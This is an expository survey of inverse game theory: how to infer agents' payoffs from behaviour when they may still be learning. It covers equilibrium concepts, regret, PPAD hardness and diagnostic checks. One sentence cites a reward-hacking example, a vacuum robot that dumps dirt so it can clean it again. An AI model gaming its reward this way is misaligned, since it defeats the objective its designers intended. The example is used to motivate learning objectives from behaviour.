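# Inferring agents' objectives from behaviour when the agents are not at equilibrium

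## The inference problem and the concepts it needs

Inverse game theory studies how to infer what agents want from how they act towards one another. Ordinary game theory predicts agents' behaviour from their payoff functions, which give what each agent gains from every combination of everyone's actions. In the inverse problem, an analyst records what the agents do and looks for payoff functions that would account for it. *Inverse Game Theory* (Kuleshov and Schrijvers, 2016) traces this problem to work in economics on revealed preference, which infers a buyer's tastes from a series of purchases and long predates any interest in computation.

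What the analyst observes varies. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, assume an analyst who sees only the actions of two players and knows neither the game nor the probabilities behind their choices. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, let the observer see those probabilities directly, though they note that seeing only single actions would change little beyond adding some sampling error. The number of unknowns varies even more. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, analysed online advertising auctions in which the data contain the bids, click probabilities and reserve prices, and the only unknown about an advertiser is one number, the value of a click. In a game without such structure, each player's whole payoff table is unknown. With ten players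 and three actions each, every table has 59,049 entries, one for each combination of actions.

The main reason to infer payoffs is that the frequencies of past actions are no longer a guide to behaviour once the rules change. If an auctioneer raises the reserve price or a city closes a road, people will act differently, but what they want probably stays the same. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, list prediction, counterfactual analysis and mechanism design (writing rules under which self-interested participants produce a good outcome) as the uses of recovered payoffs. Payoffs are also needed to judge a market as it stands. Theorists have proved that a common advertising auction delivers at least 30 percent of the best achievable total value when bidders learn reasonably well, but as Nekipelov and colleagues point out,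 measuring how much value a real auction loses requires the bidders' actual values.

Research on AI gives another reason to infer objectives from behaviour. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) observe that people are bad at stating their objectives. Their example is a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, whose best plan is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again. A machine that learned objectives from human behaviour would depend less on such statements. The agents being observed may also be AI systems. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists current ways of predicting what powerful systems will do, including Nash equilibrium, and raises the question of whether other models of limited rationality would give different predictions.

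Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring one agent's reward function from its behaviour in a task that unfolds over many steps, whereas reinforcement learning starts with the reward and searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Russell posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). His reasons, as summarised on the forum LessWrong, included that people and animals have no visible reward function and that a machine might learn a task by first learning what its demonstrator was trying to achieve. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterises all the reward functions that make a given way of acting optimal and offers heuristics for choosing among them, since there are usually many. Classical IRL assumes that the agent acts optimally, or nearly so. With several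 agents, what is optimal for one depends on what the others do, so the usual assumption is that they are at equilibrium.

### Games and Nash equilibrium

A normal-form game has a set of players, each with a set of actions and a payoff function, who all choose at the same time. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's own actions. A best response is a strategy that earns the highest expected payoff given the other players' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose their strategies independently and each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

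A game with two players, Row and Column, will serve throughout. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | *v*, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row gets 1 from playing Down, whatever Column does. Playing Up gives Row *v* if Column plays Left and 0 otherwise. Column prefers Right if Row plays Up and Left if Row plays Down. The analyst knows everything in the table except *v*.

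If *v* is greater than 1, no pair of fixed actions can last. If Row plays Up, Column prefers Right, which makes Row prefer Down, which makes Column prefer Left, which sends Row back to Up. So in equilibrium both players must randomise, and a player is willing to randomise only between actions with the same expected payoff. Let *q* be the probability that Column plays Left. Row's expected payoff is *qv* from Up and 1 from Down, so Row is indifferent when *q* = 1/*v*. Column is indifferent when Row plays Up half the time. In equilibrium, then, Row's payoff *v* determines how often Column plays Left but doesn't affect how often Row plays Up, so the analyst has to infer *v* from Column's behaviour.

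### Assuming equilibrium and inverting it

This suggests the standard method, which Nekipelov and colleagues describe as the basis of existing economic work on the problem. The analyst estimates how often the players take each action, assumes that every player is best responding to the others' observed behaviour, and solves for the payoffs that would make this assumption true. If Column plays Left in half of the rounds, then 1/*v* = 0.5 and *v* = 2. With 100 independent rounds, the frequency has a standard error of 0.05, so one standard error either way puts *v* between about 1.8 and 2.2, a range that narrows with more data.

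The best-known application is to first-price sealed-bid auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions*, showed that bids and the number of bidders are enough to recover the distribution of what the object is privately worth to the bidders, with no assumption about that distribution's shape. The formula, as Aryal, Gabrielli and Vuong (2014), in *Semiparametric Estimation of First-Price Auction Models*, restate it for identical, risk-neutral bidders, comes from one bidder's trade-off. Let there be *I* bidders, let *G*(*b*) be the share of bids below *b*, and let *g*(*b*) be the density of bids at *b*. A bidder with value *v* who bids *b* beats the other *I* − 1 with probability *G*(*b*) raised to the power *I* − 1, and on winning keeps *v* − *b*. A slightly higher bid wins more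 often and earns less each time. At the best bid the two effects cancel, which gives

$$v = b + \frac{G(b)}{(I-1)\,g(b)}.$$

Every term on the right-hand side can be estimated from the bids. With two bidders and bids spread evenly between 0 and 50, a bid of 30 has *G* = 0.6 and *g* = 0.02, so the bidder's value is 30 + 0.6/0.02 = 60. The method is appealing largely because the analyst never has to compute an equilibrium.

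The analyst still has to assume an equilibrium. The formula treats *G* as the competition that the bidder was responding to, so a newcomer who bids 30 because they have misjudged their rivals is still assigned a value of 60. Nekipelov and colleagues add that players may not reach equilibrium in practice, because it is hard to compute or takes too much information, and that a game may have several equilibria, which complicates the inversion. Even when equilibrium does hold, many payoff functions can fit the same play. Kuleshov and Schrijvers note that a payoff of zero for every outcome always fits.

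### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

A solution concept is a rule for which patterns of play count as a game's outcome. Two weaker solution concepts drop the requirement that players choose independently. Both represent play as a probability distribution *p* over joint actions. One can picture a mediator who draws a joint action from *p* and privately tells each player their part, as a traffic light signals one driver to go and another to stop.

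In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, no player who has been told their own action gains by playing another. Write $a_i$ for player *i*'s action, $a_{-i}$ for everyone else's and $u_i$ for player *i*'s payoff function. The condition is that for every action $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$,

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\big] \ge 0.$$

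A coarse correlated equilibrium, which goes back to Moulin and Vial in 1978, asks for less. The player must decide before hearing anything whether to follow the mediator or to commit to one fixed action, and no fixed action may do better on average:

$$\sum_{a} p(a)\,\big[u_i(a) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\big] \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } a_i'.$$

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium players choose independently, so a player who is told their own action learns nothing about the others' actions. The first condition then requires only that every action a player uses be a best response, which is true in any Nash equilibrium. Every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, because summing the first inequality over all actions $a_i$ gives the second.

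A correlated equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium, and a coarse correlated equilibrium need not be a correlated equilibrium. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows both with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win earns 1, a loss costs 1 and a tie costs both players 6. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players mix evenly, so they tie a third of the time and average −2. If a mediator instead draws evenly from the six pairs without a tie, both players average 0. A player told to play Paper knows that the opponent has Rock or Scissors, and cannot do better than Paper. The same reasoning applies to Rock and Scissors, so this is a correlated equilibrium, though not a Nash equilibrium. If the mediator draws evenly from only (Scissors, Paper) and (Paper, Scissors), players who follow the instructions again average 0. Committing in advance to Rock,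 Paper or Scissors would earn 0, −3.5 or −2.5 on average, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play Paper knows that the opponent has Scissors and would rather play Rock.

### Regret and learning

The coarse concept looks artificial until one asks where players who are learning end up. The measure to use is regret, which is how much more a player would have earned, on average, with the best single fixed action in hindsight. If $a^t$ is the joint action in round *t*, player *i*'s regret after *T* rounds is

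$$R_i(T) = \max_{a_i'} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(a_i', a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a^t)\big].$$

A no-regret learner is an agent whose regret shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the other agents do. James Hannan found in 1957 that simple procedures can meet this standard. A popular one today, exponential weights, makes an action more likely the better it would have done so far. According to Hartline, with *k* actions and payoffs between 0 and *h*, its expected regret after *T* rounds is at most $2h\sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$. The player does not need to know the opponents' payoffs or predict what they will do next.

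Regret is linked to equilibrium through a hypothetical mediator who picks one of the *T* past rounds at random and tells each player to repeat what they did in it. A player's average gain from committing to a fixed action instead of obeying the mediator is the quantity inside the regret formula. So if nobody has positive regret, the record of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and if everyone's regret is small, it is nearly one. As no-regret learners keep playing, their time-averaged play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Swap regret is a stricter measure, based on what a player could have gained by replacing one action with another in just the rounds where they played the original action. If no player has swap regret, the record of play is a correlated equilibrium by the same argument.

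The average of play approaches the set, but play itself may never settle. In Hartline's example, two players of the modified rock-paper-scissors take turns best responding to each other. Starting from (Rock, Scissors), they cycle forever through the six action pairs that are not ties. Each player uses each action a third of the time, as in the Nash equilibrium, so an analyst who tallied the two players separately could easily mistake the cycle for equilibrium play. The joint record reveals the difference because it contains no ties.

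### What the inversion does to players who are still learning

In the Row and Column example, suppose that the true value of *v* is 2, and that the analyst records a stretch in which Column plays Left 80 percent of the time and Row independently plays Up half the time. The standard recipe gives *v* = 1/0.8 = 1.25.

According to the recipe, Row's even split indicates that Up and Down have the same payoff, but Up earned 1.6 a round and Down earned 1. Row averaged 1.3, so its regret is 0.3. Column has no regret, because Left and Right both earn 0.5 against an even split. Row's regret doesn't necessarily make it a poor learner. For two actions and payoffs of up to 2, the exponential-weights guarantee allows an average regret of 0.33 after 100 rounds, though only 0.033 after 10,000.

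In this game, the error would disappear over time. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the long-run frequencies of (Up, Left), (Up, Right), (Down, Left) and (Down, Right). When each player has only two actions, the correlated and coarse correlated conditions are equivalent. For Row they are (*v* − 1)*a* ≥ *b* and *d* ≥ (*v* − 1)*c*, and for Column they are *c* ≥ *a* and *b* ≥ *d*. Together these give *b* ≤ (*v* − 1)*a* ≤ (*v* − 1)*c* ≤ *d* ≤ *b*, so all these terms are equal and Left has frequency *a* + *c* = 1/*v*. The coarse correlated set therefore contains only the Nash equilibrium. If both players are no-regret learners, Column's frequency of Left must converge to one half and the analyst's estimate to 2.

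No such guarantee holds in larger games. Two rock-paper-scissors players who alternate between (Scissors, Paper) and (Paper, Scissors) have no regret and could continue indefinitely. An analyst who took their even split between Scissors and Paper for a Nash equilibrium would have to rule out the true payoffs, because under those payoffs Rock is a better reply to that mixture. Observing more rounds would not correct the error.

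The analyst of Row and Column would also see nothing wrong in the short run. Left at 80 percent and Up at one half is the Nash equilibrium of the game with *v* = 1.25, so the fitted model reproduces the observed frequencies exactly. The error matters when someone uses the estimate to predict play in a changed game. Suppose a rule change raises the payoff of Down from 1 to 1.5. With *v* at 1.25, Up is never worth playing, so the analyst predicts that Row will always choose Down and Column will always choose Left. With the true *v* of 2, Column plays Left three quarters of the time in the new equilibrium, and Row still plays Up half the time.

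## Judging whether equilibrium can be assumed

An analyst who assumes equilibrium needs to explain how the players reached it. They might have worked it out beforehand or arrived at it by trial and error over many rounds. Theorists have found obstacles to both, though how much these obstacles matter varies a great deal from game to game.

### Finding an equilibrium by calculation

John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, but his proof gives no practical way to find one. Computer scientists usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-hard, but that label suits problems that may have no solution, such as finding values for variables that satisfy a long list of constraints. It does not fit the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium, because one always exists, so in 1994 Christos Papadimitriou introduced another class, PPAD, for problems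 of this kind.

The end-of-line problem defines PPAD. It concerns a network whose nodes are the 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits. Two short programs describe the network, one returning the node before any given node and the other returning the node after it. Each node has at most one predecessor and one successor, so the network consists of separate paths and loops. Given one node where a path begins, the task is to find any other node where a path begins or ends. There must be one, because the path from the given node has to stop somewhere. Following that path always works, but with *n* = 100 it could take around 10³⁰ steps, and nobody knows a method that is always fast. A problem belongs to PPAD if it can be translated efficiently into the end-of-line problem. It is PPAD-complete if every problem in PPAD can also be translated efficiently into it, so that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms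 for them all.

Finding a Nash equilibrium is in PPAD because of how the existence proof works. Farina (2024) points out in *PPAD-completeness of Nash equilibria (Part I)* that existence follows directly from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which a continuous map from a suitable region to itself must leave some point unmoved. The map used here shifts each player's mixed strategy towards actions that would do better, and it leaves only equilibria unmoved. To find an equilibrium approximately, one can divide the strategy space into tiny cells and label each corner by the direction in which the map moves it. A cell whose corners carry every label lies close to a fixed point. A rule for moving from cell to cell then traces a path that can end only in such a cell, which makes the search an end-of-line problem.

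Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, proved the reverse, that games can encode any end-of-line problem. They designed small groups of players whose equilibrium probabilities perform arithmetic, so that one player's probability of choosing an action must equal, for example, the sum of two other players' probabilities. They combined enough of these groups to make a game whose equilibria encode the answer, then compressed it into a game with a few players. Chen, Deng and Teng (2009), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, showed that two players are enough. With three players, an exact equilibrium may involve irrational probabilities, and *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) recounts a proof that finding one is complete for another class, FIXP.

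Perhaps players need only come close. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Chen, Deng and Teng's result covers an ε that shrinks in proportion to a power of the game's size. For a fixed ε, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003), in *Playing Large Games Using Simple Strategies*, found a faster method. Take any equilibrium of a two-player game with *N* actions each, draw about (log *N*)/ε² actions at random from each player's strategy, and let each player choose evenly from their own sample. With some luck in the draw, every action earns nearly what it earned against the original strategy, so the result is an ε-equilibrium. Some ε-equilibrium of this simple form must therefore exist, and an algorithm can find it by trying every possible sample. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium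 and Free Games*, gives the running time as

$$N^{O((\log N)/\varepsilon^2)},$$

which is quasi-polynomial for a fixed ε: it grows faster than any power of *N* but much more slowly than an exponential. The method matters more in theory than in practice. With 100 actions and ε = 0.1, (log *N*)/ε² is about 460, so the samples would be larger than the set of actions.

A substantially faster method probably does not exist. Rubinstein proved in 2016 that, if the end-of-line problem takes exponential time, there is a fixed ε for which no algorithm beats the quasi-polynomial running time by much. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) states this bound as ruling out, for any fixed ξ between 0 and 1, a deterministic algorithm that runs in time $m^{O((\log m)^{1-\xi})}$ on games with *m* actions per player. Golowich extended the bound to errors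 that shrink as the game grows and found that the dependence on 1/ε² is also close to the best possible. That proof also assumes a PCP theorem for PPAD, a conjecture that certain problems stay hard even when a solution may violate a small fraction of the constraints. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a "quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD" among the results OpenAI released in October 2026, which should supply what Golowich's proof needs beyond the end-of-line assumption.

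These lower bounds remain conditional. A proof that P = NP would give every problem in PPAD a fast algorithm, and P versus NP was still open when Fortnow (2026) discussed it in *Another Step Towards Optiland* in November. OpenAI did refute a related assumption that autumn, the exponential-time hypothesis for satisfiability (the standard NP-complete problem), in a proof that Fortnow (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The new algorithm reduces the running time's exponent from a multiple of *n* to a multiple of *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*). Rubinstein's assumption is a separate one about the end-of-line problem. According to *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026), it tolerates polylogarithmic losses in the exponent, so an equally large saving on the end-of-line problem would not contradict it.

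### Whether learning leads to equilibrium

The hardness results limit a defence economists often give, that players will eventually reach equilibrium anyway. *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) starts from this defence. If some easily computed learning rule reached equilibrium in a modest number of steps in every game, a computer could simulate the players to find the equilibrium, and every problem in PPAD would have a fast algorithm. Players could still converge slowly, or only in some games.

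Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, found another obstacle, unrelated to computing power. They called a learning rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments depend on that player's own payoffs and on what everyone is doing, but not on the other players' payoffs. Most realistic learning rules are uncoupled, since people rarely know what others want. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule always converges to Nash equilibrium, even if every game considered has exactly one. The Row and Column game gives some intuition for this. In equilibrium Column has to play Left with probability 1/*v*, but *v* is Row's payoff, so Column can't tell from its own payoffs where to stop adjusting.

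Rules that include random experiments can get around the theorem. Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret Testing*, designed one under which two players spend most of their time near an equilibrium. Such rules amount to searching at random until everyone is satisfied, which can take extremely long. Hart and Mansour (2010), in *How Long to Equilibrium?*, counted the bits of information that players who know only their own payoffs must exchange to reach equilibrium, treating each publicly observed action as a message. The number of bits needed grows exponentially with the number of players for a Nash equilibrium, but only polynomially for a correlated equilibrium. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2017), in *Communication Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria*, proved an exponential bound for approximate Nash equilibria as well. These bounds hold whether or not PPAD has fast algorithms. For an analyst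 with data on many interacting agents, they are probably the strongest general reason to doubt that the agents have learned to play a Nash equilibrium.

*An Impossibility Theorem in Game Dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2023) proves that if a rule maps the current mixed strategies continuously to the next ones, it cannot work in every game, whether or not it is coupled. The paper gives a game with two players and three actions each in which no such rule, however hard to compute, converges from all starting points to exactly the set of Nash equilibria. Roughly, the equilibria of this game form a closed loop, and no continuous flow can carry a space without holes onto a loop.

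The theorem has a gap because the game is degenerate, meaning that its payoffs contain numerical coincidences that almost no game has. Biggar and colleagues show that a convergent rule exists for every nondegenerate game. In the simplest version, someone picks one of the game's equilibria and the players move straight towards it, slowing down near any other equilibrium. But the players must already know an equilibrium to follow this rule, and Biggar and colleagues prove that they could compute its steps efficiently in all games only if P = PPAD. They conjecture that the same is true of every rule that converges in all nondegenerate games, and give evidence that the usual style of proof cannot settle the conjecture. The gap is smaller for approximate equilibria, because a second theorem by Milionis and colleagues covers a set of games of positive size, including nondegenerate ones.

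All these theorems concern rules that have to work in every game. Learning can also fail to settle in a particular game that is trivial to solve. Let Row and Column play with *v* = 2, and let *x* be the probability of Up and *y* the probability of Left. Up earns 2*y* − 1 more than Down, and Left earns 1 − 2*x* more than Right. If both players use exponential weights with very small steps, their strategies follow

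$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)(2y-1), \qquad \dot{y} = y(1-y)(1-2x).$$

Differentiating shows that the product *x*(1 − *x*)*y*(1 − *y*) never changes. It is largest at the equilibrium, where *x* = *y* = ½, so players who start anywhere else never reach the equilibrium and circle around it instead. If they start with Up at 50 percent and Left at 80 percent, the product is 0.04, and Left swings between 80 and 20 percent forever. Inverting the equilibrium condition gives *v* = 1.25 at one extreme and *v* = 5 at the other. With larger steps of a fixed size, the players spiral outwards.

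In this game the mean of *y* over one full cycle is exactly one half, so a record that covers many cycles gives the right answer, *v* = 2. Averaging does not work in some other games. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley constructed a three-action game in which two players who keep responding to how often the other has played each action also cycle, but each run of the same actions lasts longer than the one before, so the averages never converge.

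### Correlated equilibrium is easier to reach, up to a point

A correlated equilibrium is easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium because its conditions are linear in the unknown probabilities *p*(*a*), so any linear-programming solver can handle them. With ten players and three actions each, there are 59,049 unknowns and 60 incentive constraints, which is routine. A Nash equilibrium also requires players to choose independently, which makes *p*(*a*) a product of the players' separate probabilities, so the conditions are no longer linear. Learners who drive down their swap regret approach correlated equilibrium, and those who drive down their regret approach the weaker coarse correlated equilibrium, without solving a linear program.

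The advantage shrinks in sequential games such as poker, where a strategy is a complete plan of what to do in every situation the player might face. With two actions in each of twenty situations, a player has about a million plans, and two such players have more than a trillion pairs of plans, so the linear program becomes far larger than the description of the game. Whether a fast algorithm exists for finding an exact correlated equilibrium over complete plans had been a prominent open problem for almost twenty years. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) proved in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* that the task is in PPAD, so it is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. They also showed that the task is PPAD-complete, even for two players, if the equilibrium may use only a limited number of combinations of plans, roughly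 the square of the game's size. Deciding whether any correlated equilibrium gives the players more than a certain total payoff is even harder. It is EXPTIME-hard, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

For observed behaviour, the speed at which learners approach equilibrium matters most. Peng and Rubinstein (2024), in *The complexity of approximate (coarse) correlated equilibrium for incomplete information games*, found that a suitable learning procedure gets within any fixed error of a correlated equilibrium quickly in Bayesian games, where each player has some private information and moves once. The number of rounds needed grows only polylogarithmically with the number of actions and does not depend on the amount of private information. But in sequential games with three players, assuming that PPAD has no quasi-polynomial algorithms, learners with realistic computing power may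 need a number of rounds that grows almost polynomially with the number of decision points, even to approach a coarse correlated equilibrium. So behaviour observed over a few hundred rounds of a large sequential game may be far from even a coarse correlated equilibrium, the weakest solution concept, however sensibly the agents learn.

### From "hard to compute" to "not played"

The computer scientist Kamal Jain once remarked that if a laptop cannot find an equilibrium, a market cannot either. People, firms and algorithms are physical systems that a computer could in principle simulate, so if they reliably reached equilibrium in every game, the simulation would be an algorithm for finding one. This is a sound argument against assuming equilibrium everywhere if the hardest problems in PPAD have no fast algorithms, but we can conclude little from it about any particular game.

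PPAD-hardness concerns the worst case. The hard games encode circuits, and nobody has shown that markets or road networks resemble them. *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (2026) cites a 2025 algorithm that solves random games with payoffs of 0 and 1 in polynomial time on average. Even if hard games are unusual, though, they are not isolated points. Chen, Deng and Teng showed that small random changes to a hard game's payoffs do not generally make it easy, unless all of PPAD has fast randomised algorithms.

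Complexity results also describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they may not apply to problems of realistic size. The new satisfiability algorithm is an extreme example. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version with the best guarantee is just an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Similarly, PPAD-hardness is no reason to think that two firms choosing among five prices have failed to find their equilibrium, since a computer can solve a game of that size immediately.

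Many economic models also have structure that makes equilibrium easier to find. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, linear programming finds an equilibrium, and the average strategies of no-regret learners approach one. In a potential game, a single function rises whenever any player makes a change that benefits them, so players who keep improving one at a time eventually reach an equilibrium. Drivers choosing routes through a congested network are the usual example.

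Knowing the class of game still doesn't settle whether equilibrium can be assumed. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (2026) proves that finding an equilibrium of a network congestion game is complete for CLS, a complexity class inside PPAD that also has no known fast algorithm, even when delays rise linearly with traffic. Players in these games eventually run out of improving moves, but this can take a very long time. Zero-sum games become hard when teams replace individual players. According to *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026), two players against two are enough for PPAD-completeness. For auctions, the difficulty depends on the rules. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* lists PPAD-completeness results for both first- and second-price auctions, but also a first-price format with a unique equilibrium that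 a computer can approximate quickly. In that format, the platform keeps advertisers within budget by randomly leaving them out of some auctions. An analyst of bidding data should check the exact format before using either kind of result.

An approximate equilibrium may be enough to predict how much players earn, but inferring their objectives requires a closer approximation. Suppose that *v* = 2 in the Row and Column game and that Row plays Up half the time. Row then loses at most 0.1 a round relative to the best reply for any frequency of Left between 40 and 60 percent. Inverting the equilibrium condition at 40 and 60 percent gives *v* = 2.5 and *v* ≈ 1.67, so a loss that Row would hardly notice can shift the estimate by up to a quarter.

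Players can also fail to reach an equilibrium that is easy to compute, as the cycling players show. The computational results are a good reason not to assume equilibrium by default in large games without helpful structure. They are a weak guide in small games, where it is more useful to ask how long the players have been learning and by what method.

### What the analyst has to compute

The hardness results also affect the analyst less than one might expect. Predicting play from known payoffs requires finding an equilibrium, but checking whether observed strategies are an equilibrium under some candidate payoffs requires only arithmetic. For each player, the analyst computes the expected payoff of each action against the other players' strategies and checks whether any exceeds the player's actual average payoff. With ten players and three actions each, that makes 30 comparisons, each of which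 averages over the 19,683 combinations of the other players' actions.

Searching for payoffs that pass the check can be easy too. The observed strategies are fixed, so every condition is linear in the payoffs and the search is a linear program. The same is true of correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium. The inverse problem can therefore be easier than the forward one, because if the players did reach an equilibrium, the analyst observes it and does not have to compute it. This advantage can disappear when the analyst must also recover the structure of the game, which can be NP-hard. It also disappears when the analyst wants to predict behaviour after a change in the rules, because that requires computing an equilibrium of the new game, and the hardness results apply again.

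### Checks on the data

An analyst can sometimes tell from a record of play that the players are still learning. The simplest check is to cut the record into blocks and compare the action frequencies. With blocks of 100 independent rounds, the difference between two frequencies has a standard error of at most 0.07, so a fall in Left from 80 to 60 percent is almost three standard errors and unlikely to be chance. Only blocks much shorter than a full turn of the Row and Column cycle would show the movement, because over a full turn both players use each action half the time and their actions are uncorrelated, exactly as in equilibrium. Drift can also have causes other than learning. If costs or demand changed during the record, the players may have tracked a moving equilibrium perfectly. And an analyst can't always wait for the drift to stop, since in one experiment with advertising auctions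 the bidders never settled.

Stable frequencies are not sufficient either. If players choose independently, the joint frequencies should equal the products of the separate ones. The rock-paper-scissors players who never tie fail this check quickly, because under independent even mixing the chance of no tie in 30 rounds is about 1 in 190,000. Another check is whether the last round's actions help predict the next round's. They should not if the players repeat the equilibrium of a single round. But players who expect to meet again can have equilibrium strategies that depend on history, so failing this second check rules out only the simpler model of repeated single-round equilibrium.

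Falling regret is a more direct sign of learning, but calculating regret requires the payoffs, which the analyst may have to guess. Suppose that Left falls from 80 percent in the first block to 60 percent in the second, while Row independently plays Up half the time in both. If *v* = 2, Row's regret falls from 0.3 after the first block to 0.2 after both, as one would expect if Row were learning. If *v* = 1.25, the value that equilibrium analysis of the first block would give, regret rises from zero to 0.06. Whether Row appears to be learning therefore depends on which value of *v* the analyst assumes. Even regret near zero does not establish that play is at a Nash equilibrium.

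Equilibrium also implies inequalities that the data can violate. Checking them can rule out equilibrium only if the analyst already knows something about the payoffs, since all-zero payoffs satisfy the inequalities whatever the agents do. In the Row and Column game, Column's payoffs are known. If Row plays Up 70 percent of the time, Left earns Column 0.3 and Right earns 0.7, so Column is not best responding if it still plays Left half the time, whatever the value of *v*. Where payoffs stay the same while the rules or the competition change, the analyst can also compare the payoffs inferred from different periods. Assuming equilibrium, the two blocks above imply *v* = 1.25 and *v* ≈ 1.67. If Row's payoff did not change between them and the difference is not sampling error, at least one block was not at equilibrium.

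First-price auctions allow a similar check. A bidder with a higher value never gains from bidding less, so the values assigned by the formula of Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong must rise with the bid. Suppose there are two bidders, half of all bids lie below 30, and the density of bids jumps there from 0.01 to 0.05. The formula assigns a value of 30 + 0.5/0.01 = 80 to a bid just below 30 and a value of 30 + 0.5/0.05 = 40 to a bid just above it. No values could make both bids best responses, so the analyst must drop either equilibrium or another assumption of the model, such as risk neutrality.

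Real players can pass one of these checks and fail another. *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders, 2001) studied professional tennis players, who have years of practice at a nearly zero-sum game. A server who mixes between left and right in equilibrium should win equally often with both, and the data were consistent with that. However, the players switched sides too often for the order of their serves to be random.

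## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about payoffs

Even if the data pass every check and the players are at equilibrium, an analyst with unlimited observations could not fully recover their payoffs, because different payoffs can give players exactly the same incentives. Most weaker behavioural models leave the same gaps, so it helps to know what they are before choosing a method.

### Different payoffs, same behaviour

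Constant payoffs fit all behaviour, just as all-zero ones do, and the analyst can rule them out by assuming that the player cares about something. But multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number still leaves their preferences between actions unchanged. So does adding an amount that depends only on the others' actions, since the player receives it whichever action they choose. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, gives an example in dollars. Player 1's best responses stay the same if all her payoffs grow fivefold, or if she gets ten extra dollars whenever player 2 plays his third strategy. In general, equilibrium play cannot distinguish $u_i$ from

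$$u_i'(a_i, a_{-i}) = s_i\,u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) + c_i(a_{-i}), \qquad s_i > 0.$$

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) calls two games strategically equivalent if they differ only by the added terms $c_i$. Other writers also allow a change in the scale $s_i$. The added terms cancel in the conditions for Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium, and in the regret formula, because each compares a player's payoffs from different actions while the others' actions stay the same.

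The prisoner's dilemma illustrates how much the added term can matter. In the usual version, both players would be better off if both cooperated, but each gains by defecting.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now subtract 4 from each player's payoff whenever the other player cooperates.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | 0, 1 |
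| Defect | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

In both games a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector, so both players defect. This outcome is bad for both players in the original game, but in the new one neither could do better. Candogan and colleagues prove that if a game has any equilibria without randomisation, some strategically equivalent game has exactly those equilibria as its Pareto-optimal outcomes. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can gain without someone else losing.

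The formula does not cover every ambiguity. Tewolde proves that, among transformations that change each payoff separately, only those of this form preserve the Nash equilibria of every game. But an analyst usually sees one equilibrium of one game, and many more payoffs can fit that. In the Row and Column game, the analyst could infer *v* only because Row's other three payoffs were known. Suppose that all four are unknown. Let $d_L$ be Row's gain from playing Up instead of Down when Column plays Left, and $d_R$ the same gain when Column plays Right. If Column plays Left with probability *q* and Row randomises, then

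$$q\,d_L + (1-q)\,d_R = 0,$$

so the analyst learns only the ratio of the two gains. At *q* = ½ they are equal and opposite, but either one could be the positive one. If Row instead preferred Down against Left and Up against Right, the observed mixture would still be an equilibrium.

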